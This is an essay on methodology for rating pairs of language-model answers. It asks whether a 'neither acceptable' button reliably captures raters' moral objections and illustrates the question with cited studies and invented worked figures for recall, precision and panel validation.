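Showing each answer on its own matters because comparing answers can change the moral judgment. Bartels (2008) found that when people judged decisions to harm in isolation, their endorsement of moral rules affected how much they approved. When they judged two choices together, the total harm affected their approval, but whether the harm was done or allowed did not. A rater who sees A and B side by side may therefore focus on which does less harm and overlook a rule against helping at all. Telling raters to judge each answer as if they had not seen the other may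 not prevent this.

Using the same raters for both tasks removes one source of disagreement, but the raters still won't be perfectly consistent. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 students compare pairs of answers from Anthropic's data and, at a different time, rate each answer alone. The preference implied by a student's ratings, including "no preference", matched the student's own direct comparison in 60% of cases. Two different students comparing the same pair agreed about as often (59%). Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two tasks may measure different things.

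Raters should give their reasons when they make the judgment, because other people can't reliably reconstruct them later. Zhang and colleagues retrospectively classified the causes of disagreements in two preference datasets, using categories such as safety, verbosity and errors. Three of the researchers labelled the same examples and agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.59 for one dataset and 0.58 for the other).

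### A worked example

Suppose the test finds that 35% of pairs have two morally unacceptable answers. This figure is invented, but it matches the share of unsafe pairs in Llama 2's safety data.

| Separate moral labels | Rater rejected both | Rater picked an answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers unacceptable | 280 | 70 | 350 |
| At least one answer acceptable | 120, for poor quality | 530 | 650 |
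| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

Raters rejected 280 of the 350 morally unacceptable pairs, so recall is 80%. They rejected 400 pairs in total, so precision, the share of rejections that fell on morally unacceptable pairs, is 70%. With this many pairs, each figure has a margin of error of 4 to 5 percentage points.

These fairly good figures could still overstate how well the button detects moral objections. Some of the 280 rejected pairs may contain answers that are both wrong to send and badly written, and the rater may have rejected them for the writing. Suppose the quality labels show that 200 of the 350 unacceptable pairs were also poor, and that raters rejected 190 of those. They then rejected only 90 of the 150 pairs in which the answers were useful but wrong to send, so recall is 95% for the first group and 60% for the second. The 60% is the better measure because poor quality can't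 explain those rejections.

Precision also depends on how often both answers in a pair are morally unacceptable. In ordinary use, that might be true of only 50 pairs in 1,000. If raters rejected pairs at the same rates as before, they would reject 40 of those 50 and about 175 of the other 950. Precision would fall from 70% to about 19%, so a developer who treated every rejection as a moral objection would be wrong about four times out of five.

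Asking raters for a reason could fix much of this. Suppose they choose "it would be wrong to give this help" for 260 of the 280 rejections in the first row and 10 of the 120 in the second. If the developer counts only those 270 rejections, precision rises to 96% and recall falls slightly, to 74%.

A follow-up question asked only after a rejection gives no information about the 70 pairs in which the rater picked an answer. A developer should check whether, in most of these pairs, one answer is much worse than the other, such as using tracking software versus reading a few messages.

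### What would show that the button adds something

High recall and precision would show that rejections largely agree with the separate labels, but not whether the button adds anything for a developer who already has those labels. Testing that requires a third judgment. For example, a new panel that hasn't seen the earlier judgments could discuss each pair and decide whether both answers would be wrong to send. The table gives two invented outcomes.

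| Separate labels and rater's response | Pairs | Panel finds both wrong: button adds nothing | Panel finds both wrong: button adds something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both unacceptable, rejected | 280 | 90% | 95% |
| Both unacceptable, not rejected | 70 | 90% | 70% |
| At least one acceptable, rejected | 120 | 5% | 30% |
| At least one acceptable, not rejected | 530 | 5% | 4% |

In the first outcome, the panel's verdict depends on the labels but not on whether the rater rejected the pair, so the developer could remove the "neither acceptable" button without losing moral information.

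In the second outcome, a rejection helps predict the panel's verdict even when the labels are the same. It distinguishes firm objections from doubtful ones among the 350 unacceptable pairs. It also picks out 36 pairs among the 120 in which the panel objected to both answers but the separate labels had passed at least one. Perhaps seeing two versions of the same instructions made the raters notice something they missed when reading each answer alone.

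Small differences wouldn't settle the question, because with only 70 pairs in one row, a share of 90% has a margin of error of about 7 points. Extra moral labels might also improve the predictions only because one person's judgment is noisy. A fair test would therefore compare the button with a second round of separate labels that takes raters the same amount of time.

### One button or two questions

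The button's main advantage is that it saves raters time. If a separate judgment of one answer takes 20 seconds, labelling both answers in 1,000 pairs takes about 11 hours. Asking for a reason after each of 400 rejections, at three seconds each, takes 20 minutes. A developer could use the saved time to label more pairs or to have more raters label each pair, which would help on questions where people disagree.

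Raters who use the button also judge the answers in context. They may accept instructions shown alone but reject them once a second answer reveals a danger that the first left out. The button isn't worded as a moral question. A rater asked whether it would be "wrong" to help may give the answer that sounds most respectable. Awad and colleagues warn that explicit questions about preferences are sensitive to social desirability, although they add that other methods have the same problem.

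Supporters of separate questions can point out that people sometimes stand by the respectable answer. Moral Machine users' choices showed a bias towards high-status people, but Awad and colleagues think those users would be unhappy if a car acted on it. They cite this as a reason to let people state their preferences explicitly.

Separate questions also cover the 70 pairs that the button missed. If raters choose between the two options first, as in the two-question design, the developer also learns which way they lean. Those leanings seem to have been substantial in the kidney experiment.

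But that design assumes that every rater is willing to answer the first question. A rater who objects to ranking answers that violate privacy may pick at random, skip the task or stop taking part. Adding an "I won't rank these" option to the first question, while still asking whether each answer is acceptable, would record that rater's moral judgment without forcing a ranking.
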